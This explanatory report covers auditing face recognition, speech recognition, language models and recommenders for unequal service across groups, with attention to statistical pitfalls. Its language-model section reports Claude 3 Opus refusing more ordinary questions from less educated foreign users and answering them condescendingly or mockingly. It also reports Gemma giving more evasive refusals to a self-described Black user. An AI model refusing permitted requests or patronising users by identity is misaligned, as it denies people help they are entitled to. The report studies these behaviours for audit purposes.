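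NIST's current table of false negatives is based on comparing good portraits with medium-quality photographs from airport immigration desks, using a stricter threshold that gives 1 false match in 100,000 overall. This is therefore a more realistic test of a border system than comparing two portraits.

False matches depend much less on the camera than missed matches do. They occur mainly because two people look alike, even in sharp, well-lit portraits. NIST suggests that too little training data from a group can raise the similarity scores between different people in that group, perhaps because the software has not learned which features distinguish them. Better lighting can therefore reduce a gap in missed matches, but reducing a gap in false matches usually requires a higher threshold or a better algorithm.

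### The test of the UK police database

British police compare photographs of unknown suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office, the interior ministry, commissioned a test of the search software from the National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office published on 4 December, covers version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID.

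The test used photographs of 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches in which the volunteer was in the database and 3,914 in which they were not. The other photographs in the database were about 180,000 custody photographs, split equally between men and women from three ethnic groups.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But with no threshold it also returns candidates when the right person isn't there. The next table shows the effect of adding one:

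| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | False positives, Black women | False positives, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

At 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the groups differed in how often the software found the right person:

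| Group | Volunteers | False positives at 0.80 | Right person found at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 90.5% |

At the higher setting, the software missed Black men most often. An auditor who looked only at false positives would see a problem for Black women but almost none for Black men.

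The evidence for a gap in false positives is strong, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The standard error for white people is 0.04 points, as large as the rate itself, as one would expect if a single volunteer accounted for all the false positives. For Black women, a rough 95% interval runs from 5% to 15%. The true ratio between the two rates could therefore be much higher or lower than the estimated ratio. The laboratory did not correct for testing several differences at once. With a dozen comparisons, a Bonferroni correction would set the significance threshold at 0.004. The differences between ethnic groups and between Black women and Black men would remain significant (both p < 0.001), but the overall difference between women and men (p = 0.025) would not.

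In this kind of search, a false positive harms someone whose photograph is in the database, not the person in the probe. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would wrongly appear as the top candidate if police searched for people with the same mix of sex and ethnicity as those they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of the wrong candidates but only 1% of arrests in the six groups. For Asian men the figures were 27% and 7%, and for white men 29% and 69%. If police searched for all six groups equally often, Black women would be 37% of the wrong candidates. The laboratory concluded that whom the police search for can have a larger effect than the algorithm.

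These percentages do not estimate error rates in real police searches. The police database is about 100 times larger than the test database and probably has a different mix of people. If the formula for larger databases held and the mix were the same, a false positive rate of 0.04% would rise to about 4%, and a rate of 4% would rise to about 99%. The volunteers' photographs also had good image quality and poses, while police photographs are often worse.

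### How police argued over the threshold

Police chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024, more than a year before the public learned of the problem, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

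Those figures don't show how many useful leads the police lost, because a possible match can be wrong. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 reduced correct matches by about eight percentage points. The much larger fall in practice means either that many of the lost leads were false or that police photographs scored lower than the volunteers' photographs. The council could have checked by following up a sample of searches at both settings. The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using.

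The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, first heard of the problem in late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee local forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design", according to the technology news site DIGIT.

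### The replacement algorithm

The software was also old. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and had reached version 5.9 by the time of the report, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office chose a replacement made by Idemia, and the laboratory tested it on the same volunteers.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports no errors for any group at thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981. (Each company has its own scale of scores.) Outside that range, differences appeared, though they were smaller than Cognitec's. The nearest comparison is between settings with similar overall false positive rates:

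| | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% |

At a very strict setting of 7,727, Idemia's software found the right person in 90.2% of searches for Black women and 95.3% of searches for Black men, a statistically significant difference.

This is a large improvement, but it doesn't prove the claim in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that the new software is free of bias. The laboratory identified the error-free range from the same photographs it used to measure errors, so it should confirm the result on new ones. Finding no false positives among 60 Black women is still compatible with a true rate of about 5%. Blurred photographs or a database of 19 million could also shift the scores, and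 the laboratory notes that police may need to adjust the threshold for photographs of different quality.

The laboratory's definition of fairness is also lenient. The laboratory calls a system "equitable" if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, which is easy to achieve with a small test. At a threshold of 0.85, Cognitec's software had a false positive rate of 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women, but the laboratory said differences at that setting were too small to be significant.

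### What has happened since

The Home Office originally expected police to start using the replacement in 2026, but on 4 November 2026 it said that forces could introduce it "from next year". It also announced plans for a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules, and for a requirement to test the technology independently for bias by age, gender and race. These plans still need legislation.

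Police inspectors published a report on retrospective searches a week later. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on a report in the Guardian, the inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further checks, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on matches. Users had also uploaded photographs that were blurred or contained several faces.

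Live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, uses different software and settings. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police had paused its live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias problems.

### Have the best algorithms made the problem negligible?

Good evidence shows that the best algorithms make very few errors in favourable conditions. Idemia's results are one example, and the Metropolitan Police's use of live cameras is another. According to POST, the UK parliament's science and technology office, the cameras produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct. The false positive rate was 0.0003%. Ten false alerts are too few to show whether some groups were more at risk, but they also mean that any bias could have affected only a few people.

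Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that gaps between groups remain in NIST's latest results. NIST sets every algorithm's threshold to give the same overall false match rate, so in its tables a better algorithm misses fewer matches but does not have fewer false matches overall. An organisation that bought the better algorithm could still make false matches rarer for every group by choosing a higher threshold, even if the ratio between groups stayed the same.

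However, an excellent algorithm doesn't help people whose police force uses an older one. British police were still searching with software from 2020 after the Home Office had tested its replacement. Grother and colleagues also found that poor photographs can reverse which groups have the most missed matches. Operators may lower the threshold to get more leads from such photographs, which increases false positives.

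Staff can also treat a wrong match as proof. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he did not commit, after software matched a still from a shop's security camera to his driving licence photograph. In London, the Metropolitan Police's live cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner, who says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity. Wilding and Boffey report that, as of November 2025, British forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. That is weak reassurance, because nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a wrong match. A few cases also can't show how often such mistakes happen, or whether they happen more often to one group.

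The claim is therefore plausible for the best software when photographs are clear and the threshold is high, as at a well-run passport gate, but it is not yet justified for police searches. To test it there, an auditor would need to use the photographs officers upload, a database of realistic size and the threshold police use, and then record what happened to the people the software wrongly returned as matches. Guariglia (2025) argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that police use would be too dangerous even if the software were fully accurate, and measuring error rates cannot settle that objection.

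## Auditing speech recognition and language models

A transcript or a chatbot's answer can be partly right, unlike a face match, which is either right or wrong. An auditor therefore has to decide how to score the output before comparing groups. Language models receive mostly text, so an auditor testing them also has to decide how to indicate in a question who is asking it.

### Scoring a transcript

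To test speech recognition software, someone first writes down what the speaker said. This is the reference transcript. The word error rate measures how far the software's version differs from it:

word error rate = (words substituted + words dropped + words inserted) ÷ words in the reference

Suppose someone says "please turn the kitchen lights off at ten", and the software writes "please turn kitchen lights of at at ten". It dropped "the", substituted "of" for "off" and inserted a second "at", so the word error rate is 3 errors ÷ 8 spoken words = 37.5%. Inserted words can push the rate above 100%. All words count equally, so dropping "the" raises the rate as much as getting "off" wrong, although only the error in "off" could leave the lights on.

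The result also depends on spelling and on whoever wrote the reference:

| Speaker says | Reference transcript | Software writes | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm gonna call them at six | I'm gonna call them at six | I'm going to call them at six | 2 ÷ 6 = 33% |
| I'm gonna call them at six | I'm going to call them at six | I'm going to call them at six | 0 ÷ 7 = 0% |
| He been working late | He's been working late | He's been working late | 0 ÷ 4 = 0% |

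The software recognized every word the first speaker said but is marked as making two errors because it wrote "gonna" as "going to". If transcribers write "gonna" for one group and "going to" for another, they create a gap in error rates that has nothing to do with the software. Transcribers can also hide a gap, as in the last row, where the speaker used a form found in African American English and both the transcriber and the software changed it to standard English. A reference transcript that kept the speaker's form would give an error rate of 25%.

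Auditors handle spelling differences by rewriting both transcripts by the same rules before comparing them. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) spelled out numbers, abbreviations and shortened forms and kept filler words, for both the African American and the comparison recordings. The rules also have to suit each language. *AfriSwitch* (2026), a benchmark of speech that mixes African languages with English, has rules for borrowed words, which can appear in either English or local spelling. It also scores an empty transcript as if the software had dropped every word.

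A lenient scoring rule can widen a measured gap if it helps only some groups. In *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026) tested software that transcribes individual speech sounds. The average error rate was 41.5% for English, French and Spanish and 56.5% for eight languages with fewer resources, which is 36% higher. The researchers then rescored the same output without counting confusions between similar sounds as errors. Their list of similar sounds lowered error rates substantially in Spanish and French but hardly at all in the eight other languages. The averages became 28.0% and 56.3%, so the relative gap grew to about 101%.

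### Speech recognition studies since 2020

The best-known audit of speech recognition, which Allison Koenecke and colleagues published in 2020, tested products that are now more than six years old. It used interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers to compare software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, according to Digital Watch's *Speech recognition systems present racial disparities, study finds*. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The gap was much larger for practically useless transcripts. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that the software got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of samples from Black speakers, compared with fewer than 2% from white speakers.

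Such software had an acoustic model, which estimated which speech sounds a recording contained, and a language model, which estimated which words were likely to follow one another. To find out which part caused the gap, the researchers compared identical phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The gap should have shrunk if unfamiliar vocabulary or grammar had caused it, but it was just as large, which pointed to the acoustic model. This test can't rule out the effect of differences between the recordings, such as microphones or rooms. The Black speakers' interviews came from one collection and the white speakers' from another, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret*.

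*Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) repeated the matched-phrase test on another system. The error rate was 1.2% for mainstream American English and 2.1% for African American English. After further training on African American English, the rates were 1.3% and 1.8%. The gap fell from 0.9 to 0.5 percentage points, but about a quarter of that reduction came from slightly worse results for mainstream speakers.

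Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, avoided the problem of separate collections by using recordings from a single source, the Pacific Northwest English corpus. Although the paper is recent, the researchers tested the software in 2022. Sixteen speakers from Washington State read lists of words in the phrase "write ___ today". These are the word error rates in per cent:

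| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 9 | 24 | 26 | 21 | 20 |
| Caucasian American | 7 | 14 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| ChicanX (Mexican American) | 13 | 24 | 21 | 35 | 23 |
| Yakama (Native American) | 12 | 24 | 23 | 23 | 21 |

Amazon's software had a lower error rate on its worst-served group (13%) than any of the other three had on Caucasian speakers. A buyer who looked only at the gaps between groups would miss this. The group figures are imprecise because each comes from about four people, so one unusual speaker could shift a group's average by several percentage points.

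Scott and colleagues conclude that differences in pronunciation, especially of vowels, are a primary source of the gap. The identical phrases support this, since grammar can't explain errors on word lists. Their evidence that particular vowels contribute to the gap is much weaker. For African American speakers using Apple's software, the three pronunciation features they tabulate coincided with only 13 of 1,854 errors.

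Gaps also appear in newer designs that connect a speech model to a language model. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, built such a system by connecting OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper, to a small language model, Qwen2.5. On a test set of 26,417 recordings, the word error rate was 27.2% for Black speakers, 20.6% for white speakers and 13.7% for Asian speakers. The researchers then removed layers from the speech model to reduce the computation it needed, and retrained the part that connects the two models. With two layers removed, the overall error rate fell from 21.6% to 21.1%, so a developer who checked only that figure would have accepted the change as an improvement, but the rate for Black speakers rose to 28.1%. With eight layers removed, the rate was 51.0% for Black speakers and 26.5% for Asian speakers.

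The increase for Black speakers after the first change is statistically significant in the paper's test (p = 0.009). But the test resampled recordings instead of speakers, so it probably overstates the certainty if the same people made many recordings.

### Assistants that listen and speak

Speech-to-speech models take in a spoken question and answer aloud. In a September 2026 audit, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, tested two commercial ones, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. The researchers used speech software to produce the same 120 texts in 24 voices, which varied in gender, age and accent, and asked a comprehension question about each text. Each model answered 11,520 times. These are the shares of correct answers in per cent:

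| Accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8 | 94.6 |
| Indian | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| Spanish | 89.6 | 91.2 |
| Mandarin | 88.1 | 89.8 |
| Largest gap, in points | 5.7 | 4.8 |

The error rate for Mandarin-accented voices is 1.9 times the rate for American voices in both models. Every voice says the same words, so the content of the speech can't explain the gap.

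However, a single Google program made all the voices, so if it renders a Mandarin accent less clearly than real speakers do, both models will appear to serve those speakers worse than they do. Shamsaie and Modarressi point out that the gap also appears in OpenAI's model, but this only rules out an explanation specific to how Google's model handles Google's voices. They also checked their method against real recordings on other, openly available speech models, and the gaps measured with synthetic voices correlated strongly (0.86) with those measured from the recordings. They did not run this check on the two commercial models, so the direction of the gap is more believable than its exact size.

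### What failures cost the speaker

Word error rates don't measure the work people do to be understood. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 people in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast between 2023 and 2025. All spoke varieties of English that are poorly represented in speech technology, including African American, Caribbean Hispanic and Native American English. Most felt that the technology ignored their cultural background and needed constant adjustment to work at all. They described repeating themselves, over-enunciating and switching to a more standard way of speaking. Many blamed themselves for the failures even though they recognised that the system wasn't designed for people like them. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) had already found that errors made African American users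 feel othered.

Liang and Wassink did not survey a comparison group of mainstream speakers, who also repeat themselves to voice assistants, so the results can't show how much extra effort dialect speakers have to make. The survey also included only people who regularly use voice technology, which leaves out those who gave up on it.

An auditor can measure part of this extra effort by counting attempts per completed task. Suppose an assistant understands 95% of one group's commands and 75% of another's, and each repeat has the same chance of success as the first try. The first group will need about 5 repeats for every 100 commands and the second about 33. The real difference is likely to be larger, since a command that fails because of an accent will often fail again when repeated.

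### Three ways to test a language model

When a language model answers typed questions, an auditor can look for a disparity in three ways:

| Design | What the auditor does | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated profile | Adds a description of the user to the same question | Only the description changes | Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot |
| Rewritten question | Puts the same question into a dialect or less fluent English | Closer to what a model normally receives | The rewriting may be unrealistic or alter the meaning |
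| Logs of real users | Compares answers in actual conversations | Real language and real needs | Groups ask for different things, and logs rarely record who asked or what a correct answer would be |

These designs measure different things, so a model can pass one and fail another. The stated-profile design has become more relevant since chatbots began to store personal details and use them in later conversations.

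### Stating who the user is

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all of which are now old. In one experiment, the profiles differed only in education and country. These are the percentages of correct answers on 1,000 science questions:

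| Profile | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| US, highly educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| Iran, highly educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| US, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iran, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude showed the pattern that the researchers call "targeted underperformance", with a drop of 26 points for the less educated Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant difference. Llama did much worse with any profile than with none, and its score for the highly educated American was almost as low as for the less educated Iranian, so most of its drop came from having a biography in the prompt. On the other 817 questions, which concern common misconceptions, Llama scored higher with each of these four profiles than with none. An auditor should compare profiles with one another, including one with irrelevant details, instead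 of relying on a comparison with no profile.

Claude declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions with no user profile. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and judged 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking. Some imitated broken English. An auditor who scored only the answers Claude gave would have missed both the higher refusal rate and the tone of the refusals.

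The biographies may exaggerate the effect. One describes a less educated user named Alexei, who comes from a Russian village and writes in broken English about fishing and old cars. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such profiles are caricatures. When they based profiles of highly educated users on real students' web pages, GPT-4 and Llama showed essentially no differences between countries, although Claude still did worse for Iranians.

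More recent evidence suggests smaller differences when the profile is a single plain statement. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B that the user belonged to one of 18 groups, such as Muslims, teenagers or people with a PhD. Accuracy on the misconception questions differed by at most 3.8 points. This is the largest difference among many comparisons, so chance probably inflates it.

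### Dialect against stated identity

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the first two designs directly. They asked two small models that anyone can download, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete 2,219 sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In one version, the user said he was Black, white or Singaporean. In the other, he didn't state his identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

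Qwen never refused, but Gemma's estimated refusal rate was 7.5 percentage points higher for a user who said he was Black than for one who said he was white. When the instruction was in African American English instead, the difference was only 0.6 points. Out of about 2,200 prompts, Gemma gave what the researchers call "soft" refusals to 630 for the self-described Black user, compared with 116 for the instruction in African American English and 95 for the plain instruction in standard English.

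Haq and Saldías's own data cast doubt on their conclusion that stating an identity sets off safety filters and that dialect avoids them. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were explicit refusals on policy grounds. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which may mean that Gemma misinterpreted an unfinished sentence. Explicit refusals were most common for the self-described white user.

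The researchers also measured how closely the answers matched the original Wikipedia text, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Answers to users who stated a Black or Singaporean identity scored about 0.01 lower than answers to those who said they were white, a difference few readers would notice. Answers to instructions in dialect were slightly more negative in tone.

The dialect results depend on one invented instruction per dialect, repeated across all the sentences, and the text to complete was always in standard English. The experiment therefore shows how Gemma responds to a particular opening line, which is much narrower than how well it serves people who write in that dialect.

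### Rewriting the whole question

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, used a language model to rewrite entire test questions in African American English and tested seven models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4. Accuracy fell by an average of 11 points in social science, 10 in the humanities and 7 in science and mathematics, but only 4 in logic puzzles.

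Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, rewrote questions using fixed grammatical rules instead, for example turning "she is always studying" into "she always be studying". One of their three question sets was MMLU, which Zhou, Wan and colleagues also used for their questions on academic subjects. When the MMLU questions were in African American English, GPT-4o mini scored 2.3 points lower and Mistral 7B 1.8 points lower, while Gemma 2B's score barely changed. The two studies used different models and samples, but the contrast between their results suggests that the method of rewriting strongly affects the measured gap.

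Fluency matters as well as dialect, particularly for people writing in a second language. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) started from requests that users had typed in Chinese, mainly for help with writing. A language model translated each request into English several times, with a target level from 1 to 4 for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 translations. The researchers gave 5,000 of these to 34 open-weight models, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

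Requests rated one level higher for content, vocabulary, grammar or mechanics got answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. Spelling mistakes in a request rarely carried over into the answer, but poor vocabulary and organisation often did. That is a serious problem for people who ask for help with a letter because they struggle to write one in English.

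Not all of this effect comes from language. The content level describes how fully the user develops an idea, so a low level can mean a less detailed request. When the researchers compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, those with better vocabulary and mechanics still got better answers. Organisation made almost no difference, and requests with better grammar got slightly worse answers.

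### The baseline-selection trap

Pan and colleagues also report much larger penalties, which they calculated only from questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. This restriction is sensible because a model's failure in dialect reveals little if it can't answer the question in any form of English. But it also fixes the standard English score at 100%, so random variation can only lower the dialect score.

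Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the wording. An auditor asks 1,000 questions in standard English and then in dialect. The expected results are:

| | Right in dialect | Wrong in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Right in standard English (800) | 640 | 160 |
| Wrong in standard English (200) | 160 | 40 |

The model gets 800 questions right in each version, so there is no disparity. If the auditor keeps only the 800 questions the model got right in the first version, accuracy appears to fall from 100% to 80%. This happens because the auditor has kept the 160 questions whose answers went from right to wrong and discarded the 160 that went from wrong to right.

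Pan and colleagues' results on MMLU in African American English show how much this matters. Changes are in percentage points:

| Model | All rewritten questions | Only those right in standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | +0.1 | −15.6 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.8 | −7.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | −2.3 | −7.7 |

Gemma 2B got only 34% of these questions right in standard English, and guessing among four answers would give 25%. In dialect, about 5% of all questions went from right to wrong, and about 5% went from wrong to right. The 15.6-point penalty is therefore no evidence that dialect made the model less accurate overall. Dialect probably does make GPT-4o mini less accurate, but the penalty is closer to two points than to eight.

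The first column is also an uneven comparison, because the standard English score includes some questions that the rules left unchanged. The mismatch is largest for Chicano English, where the rules altered only 6,772 of 11,672 questions. GPT-4o mini appears to lose 6.1 points on all the altered questions but only 4.8 on those it had answered correctly, which would be impossible if both comparisons used the same questions.

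The remedy is a neutral paraphrase, which means the same question reworded in standard English. The auditor asks the selected questions again in this form and subtracts:

dialect penalty = accuracy on the paraphrase − accuracy on the dialect version

The random model would score 80% on both, so the penalty would be zero. If it scored 80% on the paraphrase and 74% in dialect, the penalty would be six points instead of 26. The paraphrase should change about as much of the text as the dialect version does. Repeating the original question word for word isn't enough, because a model set to give consistent answers may repeat its answer to an identical question but change a borderline answer after any rewording.

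Keeping all the questions and counting the changes in both directions is simpler still. Shamsaie and Modarressi applied the same idea to speech. They measured how much a model's answers varied between voices and subtracted the variation between two recordings of the same text in the same voice.

Researchers can make the same mistake with refusals. Haq and Saldías found 706 prompts that Gemma completed in some versions but not in others, and took this as proof that the stated race caused the difference. Some of those prompts might also have given mixed results if the researchers had changed only the wording of the instruction.

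### Unrealistic dialect and biased judges

A paraphrase controls for rewording, but it can't show whether anyone would write the dialect version. Pan and colleagues' software uses uncommon dialect features more often than speakers do, to stress the model. Its rules also come from speech, and people who say "she always be studying" may type something else when they ask a chatbot about chemistry. Zhou, Wan and colleagues asked native speakers of African American English to rate the realism of their rewritten sentences, which scored 7.97 out of 10. They also translated the questions back into standard English and found that 93.7% kept their meaning. That is a good result, but if the other 6% lost information the model needed, they could account for a noticeable part of a ten-point gap.

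Unrealistic text can also make a gap look too small. Pan and colleagues cite research in which models did worse on African American English written by people than on text generated by rules. The best test set would come from speakers themselves. An auditor could describe a task to people from each group, ask them to request help in their own words, and have other speakers check that the requests are equivalent.

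Open-ended answers also have to be graded. Many researchers use another language model as the judge, but that model may itself be biased toward standard English. Haq and Saldías cite a study in which reward models, which score answers during chatbot training, were about 4% less accurate on average when the text was in African American language. Haq and Saldías therefore used fixed formulas and a list of phrases that signal refusal instead of a judge model. They checked the list by hand on 504 answers and found that it worked well.

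For FABLE, the judge's scores correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of two human graders on a sample of 100 answers. That agreement may be enough to rank models, but it may not be enough to measure effects of around a tenth of a point. A judge that marked down answers in simpler English by that amount could produce much of the measured gap. The judge also received a good translation of the original request, while the tested model received only the weaker one. If the weaker translation had lost a detail, the model lost marks for omitting something it had never been asked for.

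To check a judge, an auditor can have people grade a sample of answers from each group without seeing how the user wrote the question. Suppose the human grades average 4.0 for both groups, but the judge's grades average 4.0 for one and 3.8 for the other. The 0.2 gap then comes from the judge. An overall correlation between the judge's grades and the human grades can't reveal this, because a judge may agree well with people overall and still score one group too low.

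### Real users and current models

None of the language model studies described here measured how well a model served real users from different groups. FABLE comes closest because its requests came from real conversations, but a model wrote the imperfect English. The researchers also kept only the first message of each conversation, so they could not count how often people had to rephrase.

A company with access to its own logs could ask a sample of users for their first language and for permission to study their conversations. It could then have people grade the model's answers and compare the groups' grades within each type of task, because groups may differ in what they ask for.

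The age of the models also limits the evidence. The large drops for stated profiles and rewritten questions come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Haq and Saldías tested newer but small models, and FABLE covers only open-weight ones. Shamsaie and Modarressi provide the only results for commercial products from 2026, and those concern synthetic voices. None of these studies covers the strongest text models available at the end of 2026. A company that uses one of those models can't assume that the old gaps remain or have closed, so it needs to run the tests again.

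## Auditing recommenders and search engines

A recommender picks items for each person, such as films, songs or job vacancies. Like a search engine, it can give two people completely different results that suit them equally well, so an auditor would learn little from comparing the results themselves. The auditor needs to know how useful the results were to each person, and services rarely have a reliable record of that.

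### Fairness to users and fairness to providers

Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, distinguishes user-side fairness, which usually concerns how good the recommendations are for different users, from item-side fairness, which usually concerns how much exposure items and their providers get. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a survey, gives the example of a job site where women get lower-quality results than men, which would be unfair to users. The site could also be unfair to small firms if it seldom showed their vacancies, even if every job seeker found good matches.

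An auditor measures unfairness to users by scoring each person's results, and unfairness to providers by counting how often each provider's items appear. Quality-of-service audits concern users. *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys* (Ekstrand, 2022) describes systems that are fair to consumers as providing "comparable quality of service" to their users.

### Scoring a ranked list

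Researchers usually test recommenders offline, on past records instead of live users. They hide some of the items each person has watched, played or rated, train the recommender on the rest, and check how high it ranks the hidden ones. The most common score is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. Each relevant item earns credit that shrinks as it moves down the list:

credit at rank *r* = 1 ÷ log₂(*r* + 1)

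NDCG = credit earned ÷ credit for the best possible order

With one relevant item, the best possible credit is 1, so the list scores 1 if the item is at rank 1 and 1 ÷ log₂4 = 0.5 if it is at rank 3. With two relevant items at ranks 1 and 3, the score is (1 + 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.63) = 0.92. A list with no relevant items scores zero.

The simplest disparity measure, which Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, apply to men and women, is the absolute difference between two groups' average scores. Suppose six people each have one hidden film:

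| Group | Rank of each person's hidden film | NDCG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B | 3, not in the list | 0.5, 0 | 0.25 |

The gap between groups A and B is 0.5. The average over all six people is 0.58, but the average of the two group figures is 0.5. Ekstrand and Pera (2017) report both kinds of average in *The Demographics of Cool* because the largest group dominates the average over users. A developer who compares algorithms only by that average may pick one that suits A but doesn't help B.

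Ekstrand and Pera used a different score, the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant item. A first relevant item at rank 3 scores 0.33, so this measure penalises lower positions more heavily than NDCG does.

### The Bing audit

The first large audit of this kind, *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017), studied two weeks of records from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in February 2016. The records covered 32 million searches by 4 million people in the United States who had given their age and gender when they registered. The researchers dropped anyone whose stated age or gender didn't match a prediction from their search history. This removes false entries, but also people with unusual interests, whom a search engine may serve badly.

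Nobody had asked these people whether they were satisfied, so the researchers used four signals:

- how often people rephrased a query, which suggests that the first results were poor
- how many results they clicked
- how many clicked pages they stayed on for more than 30 seconds
- a model's estimate of satisfaction, based on the outcome of the search and the effort it took

Men and women had similar results. By all four signals, older people seemed more satisfied than younger people. But they also searched for different things. About 30% of older users made navigational queries, which look for a particular website and are usually easy, compared with 13% of younger users. Younger users made more rare queries, which are harder. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore tried three ways of separating satisfaction from the difficulty of the search:

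| Method | What it holds constant | Data | Result for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched searches | The query, the results shown and the page finally chosen | 1.2 million searches | Much smaller differences |
| Statistical model | The topic and difficulty of the query | 1.4 million searches | Older users slightly more satisfied, especially on hard queries |
| Paired comparison | The query | 2.7 billion pairs of searches | Older users slightly more satisfied |

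The first method gives the closest comparison but covers only popular, mostly easy queries. It also keeps only searches that ended with a successful click on the most commonly chosen page, a flaw the researchers do not discuss. If Bing had failed younger people more often, this filter would have removed much of the evidence.

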